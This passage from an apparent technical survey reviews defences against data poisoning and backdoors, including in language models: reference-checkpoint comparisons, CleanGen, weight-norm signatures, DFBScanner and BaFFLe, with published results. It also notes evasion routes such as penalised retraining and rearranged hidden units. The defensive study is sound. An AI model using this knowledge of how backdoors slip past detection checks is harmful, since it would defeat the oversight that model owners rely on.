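| 12 | 0.46 / 1.09 | 0.52 / 0.42 | 0.48 / 1.08 |
| 20 | 0.47 / 1.58 | 0.95 / 0.89 | 0.46 / 1.91 |
| 28 | 0.73 / 4.02 | 1.98 / 3.65 | 1.05 / 3.74 |
| 36 | 2.46 / 4.10 | 5.70 / 14.54 | 1.89 / 5.80 |

At short lags, clean and poisoned images score similarly. Zhu and colleagues tested six lags of up to 24 epochs on VGG-11, and at five of them poison scored lower than clean data, making it look more normal. At a lag of 4, for example, poison averaged 0.33 and clean data 0.52. Adjusting the threshold can't fix this, since a threshold that catches more poison would catch even more clean data. At a lag of 36, poison scores higher, at 14.5 compared with 5.7 for clean data.

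These are averages without any measure of spread, so they don't show how many individual poisoned and clean images a threshold would separate. Because KL divergence has no upper limit, a few extreme images may account for much of an average like 14.5. The longest lag isn't always the best. On ResNet, the ratio of the poison score to the clean score is 1.7 at a lag of 4 and 5.5 at 28, but it falls back to 1.7 at 36 because the clean score has also risen.

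An owner who always uses the most recently validated model as the reference may miss poisoned data. That model has passed the latest acceptance tests and includes most of what the system has legitimately learned, so it should agree with the current model about honest data. For the same reason, it may also agree with the current model about poisoned data. If the owner validates often, the lag between the two models stays short, and the signal was weakest at short lags.

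Using a much older model is difficult in practice. With 40 epochs of clean training, a lag of 36 goes back to a model that had trained for only about four. No one would deploy such a model, and it might never have passed a validation test. A real system's oldest validated checkpoint is likely to be much closer to the finished model, so the large gaps at the bottom of the table may not be available. The image collections also stayed the same throughout training, apart from the poison. Zhu and colleagues compared poison with images from an unfamiliar collection, but they didn't test a data stream that drifts, as a spam filter's does.

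Another of their experiments gave more encouraging results for fairly recent references, at least for ResNet. They ran the full correction method with references from epochs 10, 20 and 30. With the threshold they had chosen for epoch 20, final accuracy was 77.1%, 77.3% and 63.6%. The epoch-30 model is closer to the current one, so all the scores it produces are lower, and presumably much of the poison fell below the epoch-20 threshold. When they reset the threshold for each reference, accuracy was 77.5%, 77.8% and 76.8%.

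Most of the loss at epoch 30 came from using the wrong threshold. An owner could easily make this mistake by replacing the reference after every successful validation but keeping the old threshold. Each new reference needs its own threshold, set with clean data. But the experiment covers only ResNet, where poisoned data scored higher than clean data even at a lag of 4, so it doesn't show that a new threshold would make detection work on VGG-11.

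An owner can find out which case applies before relying on the check. They can make some poison against the current model, then test which of a few validated models of different ages, used as references, separate it from clean data. If none of them does, comparing outputs on incoming data isn't worthwhile for that system.

### Asking a second model about live inputs

Owners can also compare two models' outputs when an input arrives for classification. For example, the spam filter with a backdoor classifies spam as legitimate when the footer contains an odd phrase. An earlier filter that never trained on the poison is unaffected by the phrase and still classifies the message as spam. The two filters disagree as soon as the attacker uses the backdoor, even if every check on the training data missed the poison.

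Wang, Hayase and colleagues built a defence around this idea in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (2022). Their main model trains on everything participants send, including poison, so it learns the backdoor. A second model trains from scratch, using only participants who pass a filter for suspicious updates, and stops early. Every input first goes to the main model. If that model assigns the input to the class the owner suspects the attacker is targeting, the second model makes the final prediction.

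When only the suspected class is sent to the second model, most inputs need just one model, and the second model can be mediocre at the other classes without affecting the result. The disadvantage is that the owner must know or guess the target class. Guessing is easy for a spam filter, since most attackers want their mail to count as legitimate, but it could be hard for a classifier with a thousand classes.

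The second model must also not learn the backdoor, so its training stops early. In a test on handwritten digits with 3% malicious participants, a model reached 99% accuracy on its main task while the backdoor worked at most 1% of the time. With 25% malicious participants, the model learned the backdoor before the main task. Early stopping therefore works only if the filter has already removed most of the poison.

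Starting from scratch matters because every filter lets a little poisoned data through in each round, and a model that trains for long enough will learn the backdoor from it. Wang and colleagues found that this happened with every rival defence they tested, even when only 3% of participants were malicious.

When 15% of participants were malicious, the backdoor worked 0.7% of the time on handwritten digits and 1.4% of the time on CIFAR-10. When 45% were malicious, it worked 5.0% and 18.7% of the time, respectively. Against the rival defences, it worked about 99% of the time or more on digits and between 76% and 96% of the time on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary digits stayed above 99.5%, even when 45% of participants were malicious.

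The second model is a newer reference than the ones Zhu and colleagues used, which helps with drift. The server trains a new one whenever the main model's accuracy on the suspected class changes noticeably. Partway through one test, Wang and colleagues cut the number of training examples for four of the digits to a tenth. The pair of models still reached 99.7% accuracy, and the backdoor worked about 1% of the time. A saved checkpoint from before the attack could serve as the second model without any new training, but it would also override everything the main model had learned since.

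### The same idea for language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an owner can compare two models at every step. *CleanGen*, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, introduced for backdoored language models, lets the suspect model write and computes for each token x_t

s_t = P(x_t | earlier tokens) / P_ref(x_t | earlier tokens),

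where P is the suspect model's probability and P_ref is the reference model's. If s_t is at least 20, the software replaces the token with the reference model's choice and continues from there.

Li and colleagues tested five backdoors that made models insert a brand name, insert code, slant their opinions or answer harmful requests. The backdoors worked in 20% to 77% of cases without a defence and in 0% to 3% with CleanGen. CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens when no trigger was present, and generating text took 30% longer on average. *CROW* (2024), which proposes retraining the model once instead, points out that CleanGen slows every query and that the backdoor remains in the model if someone switches the defence off.

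The threshold of 20 also limits what the method can catch. Since P can't be more than 1, the ratio can reach 20 only if the reference gives the token a probability of 5% or less. An attacker's slogan in the middle of an unrelated answer is easily that unlikely. But if the model has to answer "yes" or "no", the reference may well give the wrong answer a probability above 5%, and then the software will never flag that answer.

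This probably explains a result in *Merge Hijacking* (2025), a paper on backdoors that spread when developers merge several models. CleanGen completely stopped backdoors that printed a fixed sequence, but backdoors that switched the answer to a classification question still worked 70% to 72% of the time. CleanGen also hurt ordinary performance, which fell from about 85% to below 60% on two of the three tasks in the fixed-sequence tests. The reference model was trained on a different task, sorting news articles, so its replacement tokens were often poor.

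*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports a better result with a clean reference model tuned for the same task as the suspect model. Three backdoors that had worked at least 90% of the time stopped working, and the quality of normal responses hardly changed. The paper limits its claim to cases where such a reference exists. An earlier checkpoint of a deployed learner may serve as one, since it has usually been trained for the same task.

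The reference need not be completely clean. Li and colleagues also used references with backdoors from a different attacker, and the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. Two models with unrelated backdoors rarely favour the same strange token. If both had learned the same backdoor, however, both would favour the same token and the ratio would stay low. Consecutive checkpoints of one learner can easily share a backdoor because they are trained on overlapping data.

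### Checking fine-tuning data and fine-tuned models

Developers often update a language model by fine-tuning it, or training the finished model further on a smaller dataset. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a trusted model to check such a dataset before training. The trusted model writes its own response to each prompt. The software splits the dataset's response into sentences and measures how many two-word sequences in each one also occur in the trusted response. It scores the whole example by the sentence with the least overlap, so the harmless text in a long answer can't mask a short malicious line.

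On Chinese–English translation data, this comparison caught 97.6% to 100% of the poisoned examples, but it also flagged 11% to 15% of the clean ones. If 100 examples in 10,000 were poisoned, a false-alarm rate of 15% would flag nearly 1,500 clean ones. To narrow the list, Chen and colleagues group the flagged responses by their wording. Poisoned responses cluster together because they repeat the same message, while clean ones are more varied. After this step, the method still caught at least 95% of the poisoned examples in the full translation dataset, with almost no false alarms.

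The grouping step can fail when the data contains no poison. On a clean question-answering dataset, the full method discarded 9.4% of the examples because it treated some groups as poison.

Using a larger reference model reduced false alarms only up to a point. A model with 2 million parameters (weights) flagged 30% of clean examples, one with 49 million flagged 13.5%, and one with 610 million flagged 13.8%. There are many correct ways to translate a sentence, so even an excellent model's translation often differs from the one in a clean example.

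Other methods check the fine-tuned model itself. Someone who downloads a model may have no clean version to compare it with, and *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for finding backdoor triggers, assumes they have none. The owner of a deployed learner can usually make this comparison because they kept the model from before the update.

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the two models' next-token probabilities on 141 kinds of task. This measure compares each model's probabilities with the average of the two, then averages the results. Unlike KL divergence, it doesn't depend on the order of the models and can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69). The poisoned message in the mail example scores 0.17. Zhu and colleagues also tried this measure on images and saw the same trend as with KL.

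Fine-tuning on clean data also changes a model's predictions, so Sun and colleagues use divergence only to choose which tasks to examine. Their method picks the three tasks with the largest divergence, even when the model is clean. It then samples responses from both models and searches for words or phrases that recur in the new model's responses but never appear in the old model's. It reports poisoning if one of them appears in at least 60% of the new model's responses to a task. They tested the method on 216 poisoned models and report that it detects stronger attacks more often and raises few false alarms on clean models. A weak attack that inserts its message in a third of responses would stay below the threshold.

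*CANARY* (2026) compares the models' internal values at a middle layer, using a small set of unlabelled prompts, so it doesn't need to generate any text. But Sun and colleagues found that differences in internal values were no better than output probabilities at locating the poisoned task.

If the poison is a backdoor and the prompts don't contain its trigger, comparing the models' outputs can detect the backdoor only if it also slightly changes the model's normal behaviour, which backdoors often do. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five backdoors in a language model and looked for words that the fine-tuned model had become more likely to use on ordinary text. This comparison was at least as good as any other method they tried at finding the unmodified backdoors.

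They then trained the models again with a penalty for departing from the original model on inputs without the trigger. The backdoors survived, but the words that revealed them ranked much lower on the list. Adding such a penalty requires control of the training process, which an attacker who can only submit data doesn't have, so this is a stronger attack than most deployed learners face.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls, so they reflected the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. An owner who compares a new model only with its predecessor could likewise mistake the effects of fine-tuning for a backdoor.

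Comparing the weights directly doesn't require a triggered prompt. The best weight-based method in the study ranked a word related to the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, half of which used the penalty. The attacker could also evade this kind of check by rearranging the network's hidden units, but comparing outputs still worked against that method of evasion.

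## What per-class weight norms can and cannot show

The final layer is convenient for comparing weights because it has one weight vector per class. An owner could simplify the comparison by keeping only the norm of each vector from the last validated model, which is ten numbers for a ten-class classifier. Comparing norms can detect poisoning only if the poisoning changes them, which it often doesn't.

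No published method appears to score single incoming examples against per-class weight norms. The closest may be *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018), which proposes training a separate outlier detector for each class on a small set of trusted data. Those detectors score an example by its distance from the trusted data and do not use the model's weights. Experiments on final-layer weights have measured finished models, so how a norm check would score a single example has to be derived from the training rule.

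### How one example changes a norm

Write w_c for the weight vector of class c, h for the example's features, p_c for the probability the model gives to class c, and η for the step size, also called the learning rate. In this notation, the gradient step from the toy spam filter changes w_c by

η(1[y = c] − p_c) h,

where 1[y = c] is 1 if the example's label is c and 0 otherwise. If a stands for the number in front of h, the vector moves a distance of |a| ‖h‖, and its squared norm becomes

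‖w_c + a h‖² = ‖w_c‖² + 2a (w_c·h) + a²‖h‖².

The class's score, w_c·h, equals ‖w_c‖ ‖h‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two vectors. When the step is small, the squared-step term in the norm's update is tiny, so the change in the norm depends mostly on the angle. When the example's label is c, the norm rises if the angle is below 90 degrees and falls if it is much above. So a class's vector gets longer when the model trains on examples of that class that already score well for it. At one angle just past 90 degrees, the vector moves but its norm stays the same.

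The table compares two invented examples labelled as class c, one mislabelled and one clean. In both, η is 0.01, the norm of w_c is 2 and the norm of h is 5.

| Example | Probability p_c | Score w_c·h | Distance moved | New norm | Change in norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 0.02 | −1 | 0.049 | 1.996 | −0.2% |
| Clean | 0.90 | 8 | 0.005 | 2.004 | +0.2% |

For the mislabelled example, a is 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098, and the squared norm is 4 − 0.0196 + 0.0024 = 3.983. For the clean one, a is 0.001, and the squared norm is 4 + 0.016 + 0.00003 = 4.016. The mislabelled example moves the vector about ten times as far, yet the two norms change by nearly the same amount. The mislabelled example lowers the norm and the clean one raises it, but a drop is poor evidence of poisoning, because an unusual clean example can also have a negative score.

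The displacement (distance moved) separates the two examples well. For a single example it is η‖h‖(1 − p_c), which is the probability score (1 minus the probability of the given label) multiplied by the step size and the length of the features, so the owner can calculate it before training. Like the probability score, it can't be used to distinguish an honest correction from a deliberately false label.

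A vector's norm cannot change by more than the distance the vector has moved. A large change in the norm therefore means that the vector has moved a long way, but a vector can also move a long way with little or no change in its norm.

### Ten copies of the same poison

The difference between norm and displacement grows when the attacker repeats the poisoned example. Suppose the model gives the mislabelled example's true class a probability of 95% and one other class 3%. Suppose also that the true class's vector has a norm of 2, the scores have no added constants, and training leaves the features unchanged. The attacker now sends ten copies of the example, and the model takes one step on each.

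After the tenth copy, the model's top prediction is the false label, by 49% to 43%. The vector for the false label has moved by 0.41, a fifth of its length. Its norm first fell by 0.5%, then returned to within 0.1% of its starting value. Ten copies of the clean example would have lengthened the same vector by nearly 2%, so an owner who watched only this norm would find the clean data more suspicious than the successful attack.

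The norm of the true class's vector is a better signal. It falls by 3.7% because training pushes that vector away from features it previously scored highly. An owner should therefore watch the norms of all classes, not only the one named on the label. But ten honest reports correcting a real mistake would shorten the vector of the wrongly predicted class in the same way.

Displacement also has a limit, because the tenfold gap applies to single examples. In a week's batch with far more clean examples than poisoned ones, clean examples with similar features can together move a vector just as far.

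### The mark a backdoor leaves in the final layer

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) found signs of many backdoors in the average of the target class's weights, not in their norm. The paper's explanation starts from the same training rule. Most image classifiers compute their features with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so no feature is negative. Normally, a class's own examples add to its weights, and examples of other classes subtract from them. The poison for a backdoor that works on any image comes from every class but carries the target's label. Features from every class then add to the target's weights, so the average of those weights should rise.

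The average of a class's weights can rise while their norm falls. If a weight vector changes from (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3) to (−0.1, 0.3, −0.1, 0.3), its average rises from 0 to 0.1, but its norm falls from 0.60 to 0.45. Something similar happened in two of the three backdoored models whose weights Fields and colleagues plotted, where many of the target class's weights had moved from negative values to small positive ones.

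To decide whether one class's average is unusually high, they use Dixon's Q, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample:

Q = (largest average − second-largest average) / (largest average − smallest average).

Suppose a model has eight classes whose average weights are −0.012, −0.010, −0.009, −0.008, −0.007, −0.006, −0.004 and 0.010. Q is 0.014 / 0.022, or 0.64. For eight classes, a value above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence, so the test flags the model and identifies the last class as the target. If the largest average were 0.001, Q would be 0.005 / 0.013, or 0.38, and the model would pass. The test needs no data and no earlier version of the model, because it compares each class with the others.

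Fields and colleagues tried the test on 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors. When the trigger was a small coloured polygon, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored models and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Backdoors triggered by an Instagram filter over the whole image were harder to detect. The paper's text gives a miss rate of 2% for these at a false-alarm rate of 9%, but the table gives 16%. The test made no mistakes on 60 separate models that classified German traffic signs.

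The attackers in these tests poisoned at least 2% of the training data, and sometimes as much as half. Q tended to be higher when the poisoned share was larger, so the results may be too optimistic for a deployed learner whose attacker supplies a few messages in a thousand.

The test missed the backdoor in a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. The target class's average weight was higher than in a clean version of the same model, and the other classes' averages were lower. But the target's average was unusually low in the clean version, so even after the rise it didn't stand out from the other classes. An owner with a validated checkpoint could compare each class's average with its earlier value and might notice such a change, although this one was fairly small.

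TrojAI's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the same signature using the sum of each class's weights, which is the average times the number of features. It adds that the amount of variation among clean models depends on their architecture and training data. A large collection of clean and backdoored models can therefore help set the threshold, but few owners of a single deployed learner will have such a collection.

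### Whether norms reveal poisoned models

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that weight norms did not distinguish poisoned from clean image classifiers in a 2022 TrojAI competition. It used the Frobenius norm, which measures the size of all the weights in a layer taken together. Poisoned models might be expected to have larger weights because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. But the norms of poisoned and clean models overlapped so much that classifying models by norm gave an accuracy of 0.5, no better than chance.

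Huster and colleagues then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the norms of every layer. It reached an accuracy of 0.64 on models it hadn't seen, so the norms contain some information about poison, but the researchers have no good explanation of why.

These results don't show whether per-class norms work, because a layer's Frobenius norm combines all the classes. In the final layer, the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared class norms, so an increase in one class's norm can offset a decrease in another's.

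Reese and colleagues report better results from detectors that combine norms with many other statistics. They measure this by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On malware detection, the detectors reached 0.99 in two of three competition rounds but only 0.72 in the third. On object detection, they reached 0.75. Detection also got worse as models grew, possibly because a large model can spread a backdoor over many small changes. But the models also differed in other ways, which may explain part of the decline.

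The best evidence on per-class norms comes from *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Its detector, DFBScanner, calculates 13 main indicators from the final layer, including each class's average weight, norm, bias (a constant added to the class's score), and how closely its vector resembles those of other classes. Variants of these indicators, such as the number of standard deviations between one class and the average class, bring the total to 62.

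To check a model, the software takes these steps:

1. It calculates a chosen set of indicators for every class and averages them into one score per class.
2. It compares this list of scores with the average list from clean models, using cosine similarity.
3. If the similarity is below a threshold, it flags the model and names the class with the highest score as the likely target.

So DFBScanner is also a reference check, but its reference is a group of clean models rather than an earlier version of the same model. The table compares it with the test from Fields and colleagues, called "average weights" here. The smaller benchmark is a subset of the full one.

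| Benchmark | Backdoored / clean models | Method | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 1,200 / 210 | average weights | 64.1% | 11.4% |
| Smaller | 1,200 / 210 | DFBScanner | 97.2% | 0.95% |
| Full | 4,320 / 382 | DFBScanner | 97.2% | 4.2% |
| Full, CIFAR-10 only | 600 / 126 | DFBScanner | 90.2% | 7.1% |

The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate of 0.95%, but the 4.2% from the full benchmark is probably the better guide. The average-weight test did poorly even though Yu and colleagues chose the best threshold for each combination of dataset and architecture. It found every backdoor in one architecture, GoogleNet, on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but on handwritten digits it flagged 15% of the backdoored models and nearly half of the clean ones.

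They also tested each indicator alone on 780 backdoored models, counting how often the class with the highest value was the attacker's target. The norm was one of the two best indicators for most architectures. The other was "weight energy", which depends on the average squared weight and so ranks the classes in the same order as the norm. The best accuracy of any single indicator was 67% on CIFAR-10, 89% on TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and 94% on traffic signs. Every model in this test had a backdoor, so these figures measure how well an indicator identifies the target, but not how often it would raise a false alarm.

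The norm also helped detect attacks that flip individual bits of a model's stored weights while it is running. It could identify both the altered models and the target class, while the average weight could not. These attacks change the weights without using poisoned data, so a check on incoming examples would miss them.

Yu and colleagues explain why no single indicator works in every case. If the trigger changes the features a lot, training can strengthen the backdoor by lengthening the target class's weight vector in the direction of that change. If the trigger changes them only slightly, a longer vector helps little, and training may instead adjust the vector's direction or raise the class's bias. In one of their models, a ResNet-18 with a trigger blended into the whole image, the bias rose but the weights did not stand out. A check that ignores biases would miss this, so the owner should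 treat the bias as one more entry in the weight vector.

Part of the change can also occur in earlier layers. The calculation with ten copies ruled this out by keeping the features fixed. On CIFAR-10, DFBScanner found every backdoor in ResNet-18 and GoogleNet models, but only 80% in VGG-16 and 66% in a small convolutional network. The last two networks end with several fully connected layers, and Yu and colleagues think the backdoor's effect is spread across them.

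A single owner would struggle to reproduce this setup, because the researchers trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the indicators and thresholds. Their standard attack poisoned 10% of the training data. They also tried a version that needs no such preparation and looks for outliers in a group of mostly clean models. With three backdoored models added for each architecture, this version found 17 of 18 backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and 11 of 12 on TinyImageNet, with no false alarms. An owner might try the same with a series of checkpoints. But checkpoints of one learner share a training history, and if most of them already contain the backdoor, the clean ones will look like the outliers.

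### Neural collapse and the case for equal norms

There is a theoretical reason to expect a clean model's norms to follow a pattern. When training continues long after a network has learned to classify all its training data correctly, the final layer tends to become highly symmetrical, which researchers call neural collapse. Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, describe four features of this state:

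- All examples of a class have nearly the same features.
- All class weight vectors have the same norm, and the angle between any two is the same and as wide as possible.
- Each class's weight vector points in the same direction as its average features, measured from the average over all classes.
- The network assigns an input to the class whose average features are closest.

For K classes, the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors approaches −1/(K − 1). With three classes, the vectors would be 120 degrees apart.

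In a fully collapsed clean model, the per-class weight norms should all be equal, so the owner would know what to expect without keeping an earlier checkpoint. A backdoor disturbs this symmetry because the model must assign any input containing the trigger to one class, while assigning only their own examples to the other classes.

Gu and colleagues measure how unequal the norms are by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. If nine classes had a norm of 2.0 and one had 1.8, this ratio would be 0.03. The table shows their results for models trained with different shares of poisoned data.

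| Dataset | Clean | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.053 | not given | not given |
| Traffic signs | 0.180 | not given | 0.217 | 0.258 | 0.280 |

On CIFAR-100, poisoning 1% of the data made the norms nearly twice as unequal. But the clean traffic-sign model's norms are far more unequal than those of the CIFAR-100 model with 5% poison, so no single threshold would work for both. The owner would need a clean model for the same task to know what is normal. The published figures also don't show how much clean models differ from one training run to the next, so it is hard to tell if 0.217 would stand out among clean traffic-sign models.

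Researchers also disagree about which way the target's norm moves. On CIFAR-10, Gu and colleagues found it consistently smaller than the other classes' norms. Yu and colleagues' single-indicator test picks the class with the largest value, and the norm did well in that test, so the target's norm must often have been the largest. Training length may be part of the reason, since Gu's group trained for 350 epochs and Yu's for 100 or fewer, but neither group tested this. Until someone does, a norm check should look for changes in both directions.

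Deployed learners may be far from full collapse. The networks that Gu and colleagues studied classified all their training data correctly after about 120 epochs and then trained for 230 more. A spam filter that trains briefly on each week's mail never trains that long on the new messages. Collapse develops gradually and starts before the training error reaches zero, so the filter's weight norms may still be fairly even. But comparing each norm with its earlier values makes more sense than expecting the norms to be equal.

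### Why norms change without poison

Even those earlier values can be misleading, because norms can change for reasons other than poisoning, such as a change in how often each class appears. Training moves a class's vector toward the features of its own examples and away from those of other classes. If the share of spam in the incoming mail doubles, the balance between these two effects shifts and the norms change, even though every label is correct. The traffic-sign data has 210 training examples in one class and 2,250 in another, while CIFAR-100 has the same number in each. This imbalance probably explains much of the difference between the two clean models, although Gu and colleagues don't say so.

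Detection can work even when the classes are uneven in size. Fields and colleagues found that the target's average weight stood out whether the target class had 210 examples or 2,250. In the full benchmark, which targeted each traffic-sign class in turn, DFBScanner found 98.4% of the backdoors with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. But the clean reference models were trained on data with the same class proportions. A deployed learner's class proportions can change from week to week, and none of these experiments tested that.

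Adding a new class causes a different problem because the reference has no norm for it. If the new class's weights start at zero, their norm equals the distance they have moved, so a percentage limit based on the starting norm is useless. The other classes' weight vectors also change, since softmax now divides the probability among more classes. The owner could exempt the new class from the check until its norm settles, but that gives an attacker a good opportunity to poison it.

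Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also changes the norms. With a decay rate of 0.0005 and the step size of 0.01 used earlier, each step shortens every vector by 0.0005%. Over 400 steps, the vector shrinks by 0.2%, as much as the mislabelled example changed the norm in a single step. New examples of a common class lengthen its vector again, but the vector for a class that rarely appears in the new data can shrink for months without any attack.

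Norms can change when the model's behaviour doesn't. In a network with ReLU features, doubling all the features and halving all the final layer's weights leaves every score the same but halves every class's norm. Ordinary training can have a similar effect as the earlier layers learn to produce larger or smaller features.

Adding the same vector to every class's weights also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because every score changes by the same amount. In the toy spam filter, adding (1, 1) to both vectors changes spam from (0.8, −0.6) to (1.8, 0.4) and legitimate mail from (−0.3, 0.4) to (0.7, 1.4). The norms rise from 1.0 and 0.5 to 1.84 and 1.57, but the advertisement still has a 77% probability of being spam. Someone who edits the weights can produce this shift, but plain gradient steps can't, because their changes to the class vectors always add up to zero.

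Neither change affects Dixon's Q, which depends only on the relative gaps between the averages. An owner can make norms equally robust by subtracting the average class vector from each class's vector and then dividing by the average norm. This doesn't correct for changes in class frequency, new classes, or classes whose weights shrink because they rarely appear.

If the learner continues training from its last checkpoint, there is little reason to rely on norms alone. The final layer of a ResNet-18 with ten classes has 5,120 weights, so storing each class's full weight vector and measuring its displacement takes very little memory or computation. Displacement stops being meaningful if the provider retrains from scratch each week, because training can then produce the same features in a different order. Subtracting two equivalent weight vectors could show a large change only because their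 entries are ordered differently.

Norms and averages don't depend on the order of the entries, so the owner can still compare them. Sorting the weights by size also removes the effect of order, and it keeps more information than a norm or an average. Huster and colleagues found that sorting greatly improved their detector on models trained from random starting weights. Sorting made the detector slightly worse on models fine-tuned from a common ancestor, because the positions of the weights still contained useful information.

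## Testing a whole update against the last accepted model

An owner who has kept the last accepted checkpoint can train on the week's batch as usual, then compare the whole updated model with the checkpoint before release, not just the final layers. This comparison may reveal the combined effect of poisoned messages that are too weak to detect individually.

A few poisoned messages can move the model as far as many honest ones if they all push the weights in the same direction. As a rough calculation, suppose each message moves the weights by one unit. If 10,000 honest messages push in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out and move the weights by about √10,000 = 100 units. If 100 poisoned messages all push in the same direction, they also move the weights by 100 units, even though they are only 1% of the batch and no single one stands out. Real honest messages cancel out less than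 this, because the model is learning something from them, so the poison will usually be less conspicuous than the calculation suggests.

The owner still needs to know how much an honest update changes the model. Published methods differ mainly in how they estimate this.

### Recent updates as the yardstick

One option is to look at the last few accepted updates. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, designed such a check for federated learning, where encryption often prevents the server from seeing any participant's contribution separately. The server can then examine only the combined model. The check has five steps:

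1. Run the last accepted model and the new one on the same labelled test data.
2. For each class, calculate two error rates: the share of the test data that belongs to the class but that the model gets wrong, and the share that the model wrongly assigns to the class.
3. Subtract the new model's error rates from the old model's. With ten classes, this gives a list of 20 changes.
4. Measure how unusual this list is compared with the lists from recent accepted updates.
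5. Vote to reject the new model if the result is higher than its average for the last few accepted updates.

Suppose a mail filter sorts 1,000 test messages into spam, newsletters and personal mail. The old model gets 30 spam messages, 30 newsletters and 20 personal messages wrong. The new one gets 22, 23 and 35 wrong. Both make 80 mistakes, so overall accuracy stays at 92%, but mistakes on personal mail have risen from 2% to 3.5% of all test messages, while mistakes on the other two classes have fallen.

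Whether that is suspicious depends on how much these rates normally change. Step 4 uses the Local Outlier Factor, which compares a point's distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own. A factor near 1 is normal. If the new list of changes is about four times as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs, the factor is roughly 4.

In the main tests, ten randomly chosen participants and the server each ran the check on their own data, and the server discarded the update if at least five voted to reject it. Voting made a large difference. The server alone rejected 11% to 19% of honest updates on CIFAR-10 with a history of 10 or 20 updates, probably because the average of recent scores is a strict threshold. The table shows the results when everyone voted, with ranges covering three ways of dividing the data between participants and server.

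| Updates in the history | CIFAR-10: attacks missed | CIFAR-10: honest updates rejected | FEMNIST: attacks missed | FEMNIST: honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 2.1–3.6% | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 0% | 2.9–4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0–20% | 0–3.2% | 0–10% | 0% |

With a history of 20, the check caught every attack on both datasets and rejected fewer than 5% of honest updates. With a history of 10, it rejected nothing on FEMNIST, a large collection of handwritten digits, so it missed every attack there. Testing only on clean data would not have revealed this failure, because accepting every update is the correct result when none are poisoned.

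The 100% detection rate rests on at most 15 poisoned updates in each setting. A check that missed one attack in ten would still catch all 15 about a fifth of the time. The attacks were also fairly conspicuous, especially on FEMNIST, where the attacker made the model misclassify an entire class, which directly changes the error rates that the check measures. The CIFAR-10 attack was subtler because it made the model label cars as birds only when they were in front of striped backgrounds, and none of the voters had such pictures.

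In both cases, the attacker controlled a participant's training and could submit an update that replaced the shared model with a poisoned one. Someone who can only report messages to a spam filter has much less control over the weights. Their poisoned messages would probably change the error rates less, and the experiments don't show whether the check would detect these smaller changes.

### A single clean update as the yardstick

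BaFFLe needs a history of accepted models and labelled test data that the owner trusts. Some learners have neither. For example, if each update teaches the model new classes, the owner may have to take the test data from the same batch as the training data, so both are poisoned.

*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that learns a sequence of tasks, each containing new classes, without keeping any old examples. The attacker can alter the images in one task but can't see the model or any other task. On CIFAR-10, blurring the images in half of that task's classes, with their labels left correct, reduced final accuracy by 18.5 percentage points on earlier tasks and 13.7 on later ones. Accuracy on test images from the poisoned task still looked reasonable. When the model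 trained on all the classes together, the same blurring hurt only the poisoned classes.

One defence saves a checkpoint of the model before training it on each task. After training, it runs the task's data through both the saved model and the updated one. It averages each layer's outputs, measures how far each average has moved between the two models, and adds up these distances from the first layer to the last. It then plots the running total and measures the angle at which it rises. If the angle is larger than the one from a known clean task, the defence treats the new task as poisoned, restores the checkpoint, and continues with the next task.

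Pawlak and colleagues describe this as a comparison of weights, but their published algorithm compares layer outputs. The angle depends only on the first and last points of the plot, so it measures the average movement per layer after the first, however that movement is spread across the layers. An average of 0.2 gives an angle of 11 degrees, and 0.3 gives 17 degrees.

The threshold was the largest angle found across several training runs on the clean task with different random seeds. With it, the check caught 80% of attacks that blurred every class and 60% of those that blurred half the classes, and wrongly flagged about 2% of clean tasks. Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile of the clean angles raised the detection rates to 85% and 70% with no more false alarms. The 75th percentile raised them to 95% and 80%, but wrongly flagged a fifth of the clean tasks.

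These percentages come from a small test. The paper says 8% of the tasks were poisoned, but its accuracy figures fit 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, which would mean the 2% was a single false alarm. The clean tasks were also very similar, because each consisted of ten classes from CIFAR-100. If some clean updates are much larger than others, one clean task is a poor guide to the rest.

Pawlak and colleagues found that an attacker has to alter nearly every image in the affected classes to do much harm. Most people who send mail to a spam filter couldn't alter that much of its training data. Keeping some old data may be a simpler defence. When the model also trained on 2,000 stored clean examples, its accuracy on the earlier and later tasks barely changed.

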